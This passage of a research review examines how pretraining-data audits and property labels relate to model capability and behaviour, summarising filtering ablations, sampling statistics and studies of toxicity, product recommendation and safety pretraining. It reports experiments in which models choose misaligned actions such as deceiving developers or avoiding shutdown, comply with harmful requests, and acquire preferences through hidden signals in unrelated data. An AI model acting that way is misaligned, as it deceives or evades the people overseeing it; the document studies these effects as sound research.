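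The evidence for both methods depends on one person's labels. That person labelled between 12 and 21 documents per agent finding, so the defect rate for the content farm could be anywhere from 51% to 88%. Šuppa and colleagues clarified the definition of unusable text partway through, and 117 of the 255 labels predate the change. A language model turned the labels into verdicts on the selectors, and the annotator accepted those verdicts without considering each one separately. These problems cast little doubt on the existence of the content farm, but they mean that a difference of one selector between two methods is weak evidence that either is better.

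### What property labels would have caught

The propella-1 properties would probably identify most of the adult spam. The content safety property has a label for explicit sexual material, and keyword-stuffed text should get the lowest labels for content quality and information density.

Document labels should also catch much of the content farm, since its pages are incoherent. But the native speaker found only 14 of 19 pages defective when reading them one by one. If an annotator judged pages the same way, the farm would add about 3.9 percentage points to the share of bad documents instead of 5.3, and the audit would not show that the farm's pages had a common source. A developer who filtered by the labels would keep about a quarter of the farm.

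Good Czech text would get through, as in the Yiddish example. So would the articles on sites whose names start with "slo.", which the agent described as Russian health articles that someone had machine-translated and republished across dozens of domains. The human labels used to check the agent's work are evidence against treating these pages as defective, but they don't test the agent's description. The annotator's instructions accepted "a decent translation" as good text, and the annotator read one document at a time without web addresses, so could not have seen that the articles came from a network.

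The agent's method also has gaps. All seven selectors use only metadata, and those for Czech and adult spam rely on columns that already recorded language disagreements and profanity. The agent had no comparable column for commercial bias or missing text, and it reported neither as a separate defect. The propella-1 labels could supply such columns, so the two methods may work better together than alone.

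No published study appears to have applied both propella-1 and the tests from Šuppa and colleagues to the same corpus. The first release of propella-1 labels covers six languages of FineWeb-2, which include neither Slovak nor any of the eleven other languages on which Šuppa and colleagues tried their tests. A small comparison may already be possible in Swedish, which propella-1 has labelled. Some of the content farm's host names contain Swedish phrases such as "invest money", so the farm may have Swedish pages too. An auditor could pick out the Swedish documents on the same two hosting domains and check their labels.

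### How rare a fault a sample can reveal

Audits based on samples, such as the one of Nemotron-CC's tiers, have a further limit. If a fault has a true prevalence p, the 95% margin of error from a random sample of n documents is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For the Nemotron-CC samples of 10,000 documents, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points at a prevalence of 5%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Samples of this size are less adequate for rare combinations of faults. If two unrelated faults each affect 5% of documents, 0.25% of documents have both, and the margin is about 0.1 points, or two fifths of the value itself.

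When a sample contains no examples of a fault, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. The auditor can ask instead how common the fault could be and still have a 5% chance of not appearing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A fault that never appears in a sample of 10,000 documents may still affect up to 0.03% of the corpus, which is 300,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. The auditor would have to sample a million documents to lower this limit to 3,000.

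The adult site network that the agent missed has 1,717 documents, or 0.0065% of the Slovak corpus. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about an even chance of including none of them, and a random sample of 300 would include none 98% of the time. Choosing the 300 documents with the lowest language confidence revealed the network. A sample aimed at suspicious documents can find much rarer faults than a random sample of the same size, but it can't be used on its own to estimate how common they are.

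Labelling the whole corpus removes the sampling limit, but false alarms then become the main problem. If an annotator wrongly flagged 0.1% of the Slovak documents, those 1,717 would be mixed in with more than 26,000 false alarms.

To find the rarest content, an auditor needs to know in advance what to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also describes a search for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls. The search covered more than 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls and found one Nepenthes page. A random sample of 10,000 of those documents would have had about a 1 in 44,000 chance of including it.

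## Whether the properties predict what a model can do

A label can be accurate and distinct from every other label, yet make no difference to a model trained on the text. Idahl and colleagues call better training results "the ultimate measure" of their labels' usefulness, but they released the labels without any such results. They think the most important next step is to test whether documents that combine high educational value, strong reasoning and high content quality produce a better model than documents chosen for only one of these properties.

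At least two large projects are well placed to run this test. In July 2026, OpenEuroLLM, which hosts the labels, was training Prelude 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on a planned 10 trillion tokens. The model card does not mention propella-1 and leaves the details of the corpus to a separate repository, so it is unclear from the card whether the labels were used. Even if they were, measuring their effect would require a second model trained on text chosen another way. OpenEuroLLM has also published smaller models for comparing data mixtures, but their names refer to whole corpora and mixing ratios rather than properties.

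The second project is Soofi, run by a German consortium. Germany's economics ministry supports ellamind, the company behind propella-1, through this project. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*, the project has a technical report on pretraining its own model, Soofi S. A project summary from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing partnership, describes a multilingual annotator model and a 75% cut in the compute needed to match a baseline. The cut came from training on synthetic text, not from filtering by labels.

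Other schemes have training results. Idahl and colleagues cite Meta-rater as evidence that selecting on several dimensions can double how fast a model improves. Meta-rater's learned weights could explain part of that gain, so the result does not show how much the properties themselves contribute. They also cite Myntti and colleagues (2025), who selected text by register and found that the choice could help or harm the trained model. Registers, such as news reports and recipes, are not ranked by quality, so this suggests that the kind of text matters apart from its quality. Essential-Web and CuraWeb provide more detail.

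### Essential-Web's filters

*Essential-Web v1.0* tested its labels in four subjects. It first trained two models of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens each, one on the DCLM corpus alone and the other on equal parts of DCLM and Python code. It then continued training copies of these models on 80 billion tokens from each dataset being compared, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to zero, a step called annealing. A model trained from scratch on only 80 billion tokens would do little better than guessing on hard tests, so the differences between datasets would hardly show.

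For each subject, they built one dataset with labels alone and another that also used a quality classifier. These are the average scores, calculated from the individual benchmark results:

| Subject | Best rival dataset | Labels alone | Labels and a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tests) | 23.5 (FineMath) | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Web code (3 tests) | 35.2 (DCLM) | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine (5 tests) | 37.2 (DCLM) | 37.0 | 40.4 |
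| Science and technology (1 test) | 27.7 (DCLM) | 29.1 | 34.5 |

The headline results, all from the last column, are 8.0% below the best rival in mathematics and above it by 14.3% in code, 8.6% in medicine and 24.5% in science. With labels alone, the model beat the best rival only in science. That 1.4-point lead could easily be chance, because each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.8.

The labels still helped. In medicine and science, the last column uses the same DCLM classifier and cutoff as the DCLM corpus, so the gain over DCLM comes mostly from the labels, although the two corpora were also cleaned differently. The science test has four options per question, so guessing gets 25%. The DCLM model scored 2.7 points above that, the labels-only model 4.1 and the combined model 9.5. The labels and the classifier evidently select for different things, and in science the combination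 worked much better than either did alone.

But the science filter chose documents by subject, page type and reasoning at once. A model trained on more science should do better on a science test even if the reasoning labels were worthless. To find out what the reasoning labels added, the developers would have needed another dataset, chosen by subject and classifier only.

The mathematics experiment comes closer to a direct comparison of several properties with one score. The labels-only dataset contains mathematics pages that the annotator also judged technically correct and well reasoned. For the other dataset, the developers used a single specialised classifier, from FineMath, to select the best of all the pages labelled as mathematics. The dataset selected with the single score came out 0.7 points ahead, well within the margin of error. So in the one subject where the two approaches are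 compared on fairly equal terms, there is no clear difference between them.

The code result is the weakest of the four. Models trained on each of the datasets did about equally well on the two code-writing tests. Nearly all of the gain came from multiple-choice questions on computer science, where the score rose from 32% to 47%. The winning dataset also included mathematics pages, which the labels-only dataset did not target, and was almost four times as large. Either difference could have contributed to the gain.

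Text can teach a model mathematics without being about mathematics. When the developers labelled FineMath, the best mathematics dataset, only 61.9% of its documents counted as mathematics. Physics and economics were common among the rest. Keeping only the documents labelled as mathematics would have removed more than a third of the dataset.

### CuraWeb's gain and where it comes from

For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. They also scored 50 million documents from each corpus with their own annotator:

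| Corpus | Average value score | Average of ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 44.26 | 28.02 |
| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 48.07 | 47.16 |
| Dolma 3 | 0.457 | 45.30 | 40.56 |
| DCLM | 0.448 | 46.25 | 39.15 |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 45.73 | 36.25 |

CuraWeb beat DCLM, the next best, by 1.8 points. When Li and colleagues extended both runs to a trillion tokens, the lead did not shrink (it was 1.95 points). But MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro and a set of school mathematics problems account for about 90% of the total gain. On WinoGrande, a commonsense test, CuraWeb did 2.6 points worse.

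The recipe changed a great deal at once. It included looser rules, a filter on four of the nine scores, a second pass to remove near-copies, and a sampling step that favoured documents with high value scores and unusual content. Li and colleagues took out some of these parts one at a time:

- Without the filter on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, results were about the same.
- Without the second pass for near-copies, they got worse.
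- With uniform sampling in place of the weighted kind, they also got worse.

The first result is the study's most direct test of property labels, and it found no clear benefit. Li and colleagues argue that their filtering pipeline doubles the amount of good text, presumably compared with the customary strict rules, which would have kept only about half as many documents. If so, the extra text came from loosening the rules, and the score filter, which only removes documents, was used to clean up afterwards.

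The third result favors the labels more, because the sampling weights depend partly on the four value scores. But the weights also depend on diversity, and Li and colleagues did not test the two separately. They also did not run the same pipeline with a single quality score, which would test whether having several properties helped.

The table also allows a rough check on whether the scores predict the benchmark results. Across the five corpora, the correlation between the value score and the benchmark average is −0.23. Without FineWeb-Edu, it is 0.78. With so few corpora, one unusual corpus is enough to change the sign of the correlation. FineWeb-Edu is unusual in how concentrated its subjects are. Its top three categories make up 48.2% of its documents, against 26.5% for CuraWeb's top three. Its MMLU result is also oddly low. Guessing would get 25%, and Penedo and colleagues reported 37%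 for a smaller model trained on the same corpus, probably because they formatted the questions differently.

### Scores and results in fine-tuning

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked such predictions more systematically. They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished base model further on a much smaller set of instructions and answers. They gathered 8 to 14 public datasets for each of six domains (general text, mathematics, science, medicine, finance and law). They fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested the resulting models. Then they calculated how well 18 metrics, including the four QuRating criteria and the FineWeb-Edu classifier, had predicted the test results.

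None of the existing metrics was reliable in every domain. Some had positive correlations in some domains and negative ones in others, so a developer who followed them in the wrong domain would have picked the worse data. QuRating's score for required expertise did well in mathematics and science but failed on general text and medicine. Its score for educational value was of little use in any domain. The average correlation stayed between -0.31 and 0.31.

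The best predictor overall was not a quality score at all. Liang and colleagues proposed a measure of how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset for the domain. It converts the examples in both into embeddings and calculates

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ come from the dataset, y and y′ come from the reference, and k is near 1 for similar embeddings and near 0 for very different ones. If the two datasets are alike, the terms cancel and the distance is close to zero. The closer the dataset was to the reference, the better the fine-tuned model tended to do. The average correlation was above 0.7 in mathematics, science and medicine, though much weaker in finance and law.

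The datasets' subject matter may largely explain this. Only three of the ten datasets used for the mathematics results were about mathematics, and a score that only identified those three would probably have predicted the results quite well.

Some of the changes of sign are probably noise, because the correlations are computed over few datasets. With 8 datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 14 datasets about 0.53. If the observed correlation is 0.3 among ten datasets, the true one could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. There are also 324 correlations across the 18 metrics, six domains and three models, and about 16 of them would look significant by chance. This noise doesn't excuse the metrics, since a developer with a handful of datasets faces it too.

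In separate experiments, Liang and colleagues used language models and automated pipelines to turn finance and science textbooks into questions and answers, then added these to a general instruction set. With Llama-3.1-8B, all 12 methods raised the finance score, from 15.1 to between 27.4 and 36.5, but lowered the science score, from 13.2 to 9.3 or less.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to pretraining. Property labels could be better predictors there, because the QuRating criteria and the FineWeb-Edu classifier were made for web pages rather than instructions with answers, and because a base model already knows a lot before fine-tuning starts. But the main difficulty remains, since pretraining datasets also differ in many ways at once.

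### What else a filter changes

Suppose commercial bias has no effect on what a model learns. A corpus has 30 science pages and 70 pages on other subjects, and 3 of the science pages and 28 of the others are heavily commercial. A developer removes these 31 pages, leaving 27 science pages out of 69, so the share of science rises from 30% to 39%. The trained model does better on science questions because of that larger share, but the developer wrongly concludes that commercial bias had been hurting it.

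This is confounding, where a third factor, here the subject, varies with the property and affects the result. The effect can be large. Wettig and colleagues reproduced most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit by copying only its mixture of topics and formats. CuraWeb's mixture shifted in a similar way, with science and technology rising from 19.7% of the documents after the rules to 33.6% of the final corpus, which is a good reason to expect higher scores on MMLU.

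In CuraWeb, the filter on value scores also raised average document length by about half. Longer documents give a model more training in connecting distant parts of a text, regardless of their other merits. A filter on commercial bias would probably also raise the average length, because many sales pages are short.

Most filters also reduce variety. Li and colleagues measured the entropy of the subject mixture, which was 4.42 bits before the value filter and 4.30 in the final corpus, CuraWeb. FineWeb-Edu has 3.73. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy shows that CuraWeb is as varied as a corpus with about 20 equally common subjects, and FineWeb-Edu as one with about 13. The loss of variety could offset a real benefit of the property and hide it.

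Some of the rival datasets' disadvantage in the Essential-Web experiments may come from repeated text. Every model trained for 80 billion tokens during annealing, regardless of the size of its dataset. OpenWebMath, one of the rival mathematics datasets, has 12 billion tokens, so the model went through it almost seven times. The rival medical dataset has 24 billion, which meant more than three passes. The medical dataset built with labels and the classifier has 205 billion, so no text had to be repeated.

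The effect of a filter can also depend on model size, so a filter that helps a small model may not help a larger one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares an unfiltered pool of web text with several filtered versions of it, from single cleaning rules to the full DCLM recipe. Large enough models reached lower loss on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version, and the lowest loss of all came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. This is probably because a filtered corpus is smaller, so a long training run exhausts it sooner. These results may not carry over to benchmark accuracy, because Nait Saada and colleagues found that either loss or accuracy can improve while the other gets worse.

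### A controlled test of commercial bias

A training ablation could separate the effect of commercial bias from these other changes. No one appears to have published one using the propella-1 labels, but the data for one exists, since the labels cover 156 million English documents from Nemotron-CC's high tier. If 5% of those documents are heavily commercial and average 700 tokens each, that subset contains about 5.5 billion tokens.

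A researcher would first remove near-copies, then build three corpora of 30 billion tokens:

| Corpus | 27 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial (C) | Shared, unbiased text | Heavily commercial pages |
| Matched (M) | The same shared text | Unbiased pages, each matched to one of the commercial pages |
| Filtered (F) | The same shared text | Unbiased pages chosen at random |

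Matching means that the seller's tutorial on soil acidity, for example, is replaced by a neutral tutorial on a similar subject, of similar length and equally complete. No corpus repeats any text, and all the models have the same size and training settings. If C, M and F also stand for the trained models' average scores, then

F − C = (M − C) + (F − M).

The left side is the gain from filtering out commercial pages. The first term on the right is the part due to commercial bias, and the second is the part due to subject, length and everything else that changes with commercial bias. If the scores were 50.0 for C, 50.2 for M and 51.0 for F, the filter would raise the score by 1 point, but only 0.2 points of that would be due to commercial bias.

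Subject, page type, length and content integrity are straightforward properties to match on. Educational value is harder to use because the rubric has a cap for heavy advertising. A commercial page labelled "moderate" would have had to overcome that cap, so it may teach more than a neutral page with the same label. Reasoning indicators would be a safer choice because they have no such cap.

Sales pages are often repetitive because they are selling something, so repetition may be one way commercial bias harms a model. Matching on information density would then remove that part of the harm from the comparison. The researcher could build the matched corpus twice, once matching on density and once not, and the difference between the results would indicate how much of the harm comes from repetition.

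Labelling errors would make the effect look smaller than it is. With the error rates used earlier and a true prevalence of 5%, 46% of the flagged pages and 1% of the rest would really be biased. The share of biased pages would then differ by 45 percentage points between the commercial and matched groups instead of 100, so a real effect of one point would show up as less than half a point. It would be worth having people check a few hundred pages from each group before training.

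The experiment also needs repeated runs, because two models trained on the same kind of text with different random seeds do not get the same score. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, detecting a difference δ four times out of five, at the 5% level, takes about

n = 15.7 · (σ/δ)²

runs per corpus. In the study that removed the correlations between 11 scores, two results for the same method differed by 0.7 points, which suggests a σ of about 0.5. At that level of noise, a one-point effect needs four runs per corpus and a half-point effect needs 16. Most published comparisons of corpora seem to rest on a single run of each, so differences of half a point between them mean very little.

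Matching can only control for differences that someone has measured, and commercial pages may also differ from neutral ones in accuracy, tone or the kind of site they come from. A language model could instead write two versions of each page with the same facts, one with the sales talk and one without. The model has to write both versions, because comparing an original page with a rewritten one would also measure the effect of the model's writing style. This method controls the content much better than matching does, but it tests advertising written by a model, which may differ from real advertising. If both methods gave similar answers, the result would be fairly convincing.

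With some changes, the design could also test whether three properties together are better than one, which is the question Idahl and colleagues want answered. The main problem is that requiring all three makes the filter much stricter. If filtering on each of three unrelated properties keeps a fifth of all documents, requiring all three keeps only 0.8%. Comparing that with a filter on one property would mostly measure the effect of strictness. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to select the same amount of text using the single property. A scale with five labels is too coarse for that, so each property would need a continuous score.

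### What small models can show

Training a model takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or around 125 hours on one H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. Sixteen runs on each of the three corpora would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. At the speed Idahl and colleagues measured, labelling the three billion documents in their first release would take 31,000 hours on the same hardware, so the computing time for the test is not much of an obstacle.

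Training small models is a good way to detect large differences between corpora, so a developer choosing between whole corpora can learn a lot from a model that takes a day to train. OpenEuroLLM (2025) trained models of 130 million, 400 million, 1.3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on a range of datasets and compared them on 11 benchmarks. Some datasets, including DCLM and the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, gave better results even at the smaller sizes.

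Small models are much less useful for testing abilities they do not have. In the CuraWeb comparison, the model trained on DCLM solved 3.7% of the school mathematics problems, even with 3 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model would probably solve fewer, so text that helps with multi-step reasoning might not visibly change its score. If the test of commercial bias found no effect on such problems, that would be weak evidence that there is none.

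Essential-Web avoided this problem by annealing a model that already had some ability. This takes less compute, but it tests only how text affects a model late in training. The model had already trained on 320 billion tokens of DCLM text and learned much of what general web pages can teach, so specialised text has an advantage at that stage that it might not have at the start. Annealing could also understate the harm done by bad text, because the model learned most of its behaviour before training on any.

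The best way to avoid being misled by a small-scale result is to repeat the test at several model sizes and look at the trend. If removing commercial pages improved scores by 1.0 point at 400 million parameters, 0.6 at 1 billion and 0.2 at 3 billion, it would be unwise to expect any benefit at 70 billion. A steady gain would be some reason to expect the benefit to last, at least until the filtered text ran out. The larger models should also train on more tokens, because short runs do not use up the filtered text and so do not show the advantage of a larger, unfiltered pool.

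## Whether an audit can predict how a model behaves

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do rather than how it behaves, meaning what it favours, refuses, reveals or repeats when it could have done something else. Several propella-1 properties, including commercial bias, reflect concerns about behaviour, but Idahl and colleagues have not tested whether training on text with these labels affects how a model behaves.

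Suppose an audit finds that 8% of the documents in a corpus are heavily commercial, and a developer concludes that a model trained on it will promote products. The conclusion depends on four links:

- exposure: the model reads the commercial text during training;
- learning: reading it makes the model more inclined to promote products;
- survival: the inclination outlasts the later training that turns the model into an assistant;
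- expression: the assistant promotes products when people ask it ordinary questions.

An audit measures only exposure. No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the amount of commercial text in pretraining and then measures how much the model promotes products, so the evidence on the other three links comes mostly from studies of other kinds of text.

### How much of the text the model reads

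The 8% is a share of documents, but a model trains on tokens. If the commercial pages average 350 tokens and the others 700, commercial text makes up 4.2% of the tokens. If the developer also trains on the other pages twice and the commercial ones once, the share falls to 2.1%. With the error rates used earlier (a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95), a measured prevalence of 8% means a true prevalence of 4%, which lowers the share further to about 1%. An auditor can correct for the labeling errors and weight each document by its length and the number of times the model will train on it.

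An accurate measure of how much of a certain kind of text a model sees in training does not show whether that text changes the model's behavior. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web text in some smaller languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. To see whether state media influence a model's answers, the study used a separate test in which models looked up the articles while answering. Text that a model reads while answering may affect it differently than the same text would in training.

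### Knowledge and tendencies

The best evidence that pretraining text affects what a model learns concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed subject, they scored at chance when they rated each possible answer separately. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

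If an audit finds almost nothing on a specific subject, it is reasonable to expect that a model trained on the text will know little about it. The audit would have to be very thorough, though, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much text rather than too little. The expectation also fails when the model can look things up. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

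They also tried adding deliberately false text on the subject, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. It often raised the filtered models' scores instead, so a label for factual accuracy would have been a poor guide to its effect. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the questions. Such hints are a problem for tests of behaviour in general. On the original version of this test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%.

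A model's tendencies are harder to predict than its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of the same size on the same amount of web text, varying only what the text contained about AI systems. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they used a list of terms to flag documents, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For the last two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the unfiltered text. In these documents, AI systems misbehaved for one model and behaved well for the other.

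The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users intended, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two thirds of the scenarios. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any later training:

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered | Other scenarios |
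|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is direct evidence that pretraining text can change a tendency, at least when the model chooses between two written options. Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs with other random seeds, but the larger differences are well beyond what chance is likely to produce.

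The table also shows what an auditor would need in order to forecast behaviour. The simplest forecast is

B = B₀ + a·π

where π is the percentage of training text with some label, B₀ is how often the model would show the behaviour without that text, and a is the change for each percentage point. An audit supplies π, and only an experiment can supply a. Here a is about +6 points for text about misbehaving AI in the covered scenarios and 0 in the others. For text about well-behaved AI, it is −36 and −34. An audit that simply counted documents about AI would combine text with opposite effects. The same goes for counting documents about business when the worry is sales talk, so propella-1's separate label for commercial bias is at least the right kind of label.

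### A strong correlation with political text

Without such experiments, researchers can compare what is in a corpus with how existing models behave. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of open models whose corpora do not overlap. They took a random sample of documents from each corpus, and language models picked out the politically engaged ones and labelled their positions on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, the stance of a corpus is

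(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. To find the models' own stances, the researchers collected answers to 239 policy statements, with 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance.

Across the eight issues, the stances of the models and their training text had an average correlation of 0.88. That looks like strong support for predicting conduct from an audit. However, the pretraining corpora also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model should match a corpus it has never read almost as well as its own. If corpora A and B have a correlation r_AB, and a model has a correlation r_A with corpus A, its correlation with B must be at least

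r_A·r_AB − √( (1 − r_A²)(1 − r_AB²) ).

The OLMo 3 base model has a correlation of 0.92 with its main corpus. The two corpora have a correlation of 0.96 with each other (r_AB), so the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least 0.77. The comparison therefore can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus rather than from something all the corpora and models share, such as opinions common in English web text.

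A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's positions are as strong as those in its corpus. It would be 1 even if the model held every position twice as strongly. Ceron and colleagues call their result associative rather than causal, and suggest changing the training text to see whether the models' stances change too.

### After further training

Most people use a model only after developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Developers often follow this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. A good tendency from pretraining can survive both stages. Tice and colleagues put all four of their models through them. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered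 model.

The harm from text about misbehaving AI did not persist in the same way. After the same later training, the model trained on that text chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. Some of the harm did persist when Tice and colleagues instead added the same kind of text near the end of pretraining. Timing also mattered for examples of AI behaving well. Adding half a billion tokens of them in a final stage reduced misaligned choices to 15.2% in the finished model, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many tokens were spread over the whole of training. In both cases, the text's prevalence in the whole corpus would be misleading because it doesn't show when the model was trained on the text.

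Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found an even clearer reversal. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice, then measured how toxic the models' writing was on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results on one set of prompts, ToxiGen, for clean text and for the mixture with 10% toxic text:

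| Later treatment | Clean text | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text. Toxic text made the untreated model worse, as an auditor would expect, but with any of the four treatments, the model trained on toxic text did better than the one that wasn't. In the forecasting formula, a is about +0.8 points per percentage point of toxic text before later training and −1.1 after DPO, so an auditor who doesn't know what training will follow can't predict the direction of the effect.

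The explanation from Li and colleagues is that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and has more concepts than independent directions. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction overlaps heavily with others, so suppressing it disturbs unrelated abilities. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell as they added examples of a rare pattern. In the larger models, simple classifiers reading the internal activity could recognise toxic text slightly better after training on 4chan. The benefit had a limit, since steering worked less well when the toxic share went above 10%. The models were also small and 4chan is an extreme source, so 10% is not a target for other corpora.

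Results from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, point the same way, and they bear directly on audits. The researchers propose that every new dataset come with a "data safety report card", showing how its documents are distributed on a scale from 0 (safest) to 5 and how often harmful phrases occur. They then trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of text, gave them safety training, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. Finally, they counted how often the models complied with harmful requests:

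| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus reworded versions of those scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The corpus with the best possible audit scores produced the worst-behaved model. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The selected text may also have been less varied, which could explain part of the five-point rise. The improvements further down the table came from text written to teach the model about harm, so they show the value of that teaching rather than of the labels.

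Right after safety training, models with and without the special pretraining seemed about equally safe. Fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful compliance in the ordinary model, but hardly changed it in the model with the special pretraining. The effect of pretraining had lasted through safety training, although it didn't show until after the fine-tuning.

To reconcile these results with their own success at filtering, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it. They suggest that a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, and that a model may have to recognise it in order to avoid it. The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit this hypothesis, since removing text about AI did reduce the misaligned choices a model made before later training. Commercial bias is clearly a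 tendency, so if the hypothesis is right, a developer who removed every sales pitch might end up with a model that is worse at recognising them.

### Recommending products

The closest research to a commercial test examines which brands models choose. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. The models mostly named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly named Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer differed between the two questions in 26 of the 42 categories, usually changing from a market leader to a smaller or more specialist brand.

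To find out where the preference came from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining had already linked some brands to recommendations. One base model completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, but completed a sentence recommending a good browser with Firefox in 13 of 20. Fine-tuning on good answers had little effect. DPO then raised the probability of the recommended brand over the better-known one by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model.

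This is some evidence for learning, because the association between brands and advice must come from pretraining text. But Parikh did not vary that text, so the source could be advertising, independent reviews or forum posts. The finding is also evidence that later training can change which product a model recommends. The shift away from market leaders doesn't suggest that the models simply repeat the brand people mention most.

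*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compares models' recommendations with several measures of a brand's prominence. Google searches for the brand predicted the recommendations best, and advertising spending added little once the analysis included the other measures. But advertising may work partly by making people search for a brand, so this method may understate its influence. Spending is also only loosely related to how many sales pages end up in a corpus.

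How a model's preference shows up depends heavily on the request. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models almost always chose the known brand when products were otherwise identical, but any difference in quality removed the advantage. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about thirty tokens to the user's request stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except harmful ones. A model could therefore have learned to favour certain products but rarely do so in ordinary use. It could also promote products because the company that deployed it told it to.

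Tests of the finished model can separate some of these influences. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) describes one test that swaps real and invented brand names in the same product description, and another that compares answers with web search on and off. But a model may not use search even when it is on. In a small check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories and used it for none.

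### Effects that no document shows

Some effects of training come from documents that an annotator would not recognise as relevant. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used for DPO in OLMo 3 for requests for advice in the 26 categories. In three pairs, the better answer named the brand that models ended up picking, and in one pair the worse answer did. An auditor reading these pairs would have had no reason to expect a change in brand preferences. The effect also went beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller OLMo 3 model gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining and 67% after DPO.

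Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the language models that judged which answers were better. In the one case with a single judge, DPO moved the model's picks towards that judge's favourite brands by 8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a related effect in *Subliminal Learning*. A model with a particular preference wrote unrelated material, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that material acquired the preference, although no reader could have found it in the numbers. This happened only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model. The effect is therefore unlikely to matter much for ordinary web pages, which many people and many different models have written, but it could matter for synthetic text that a developer generates with a model closely related to the one being trained.

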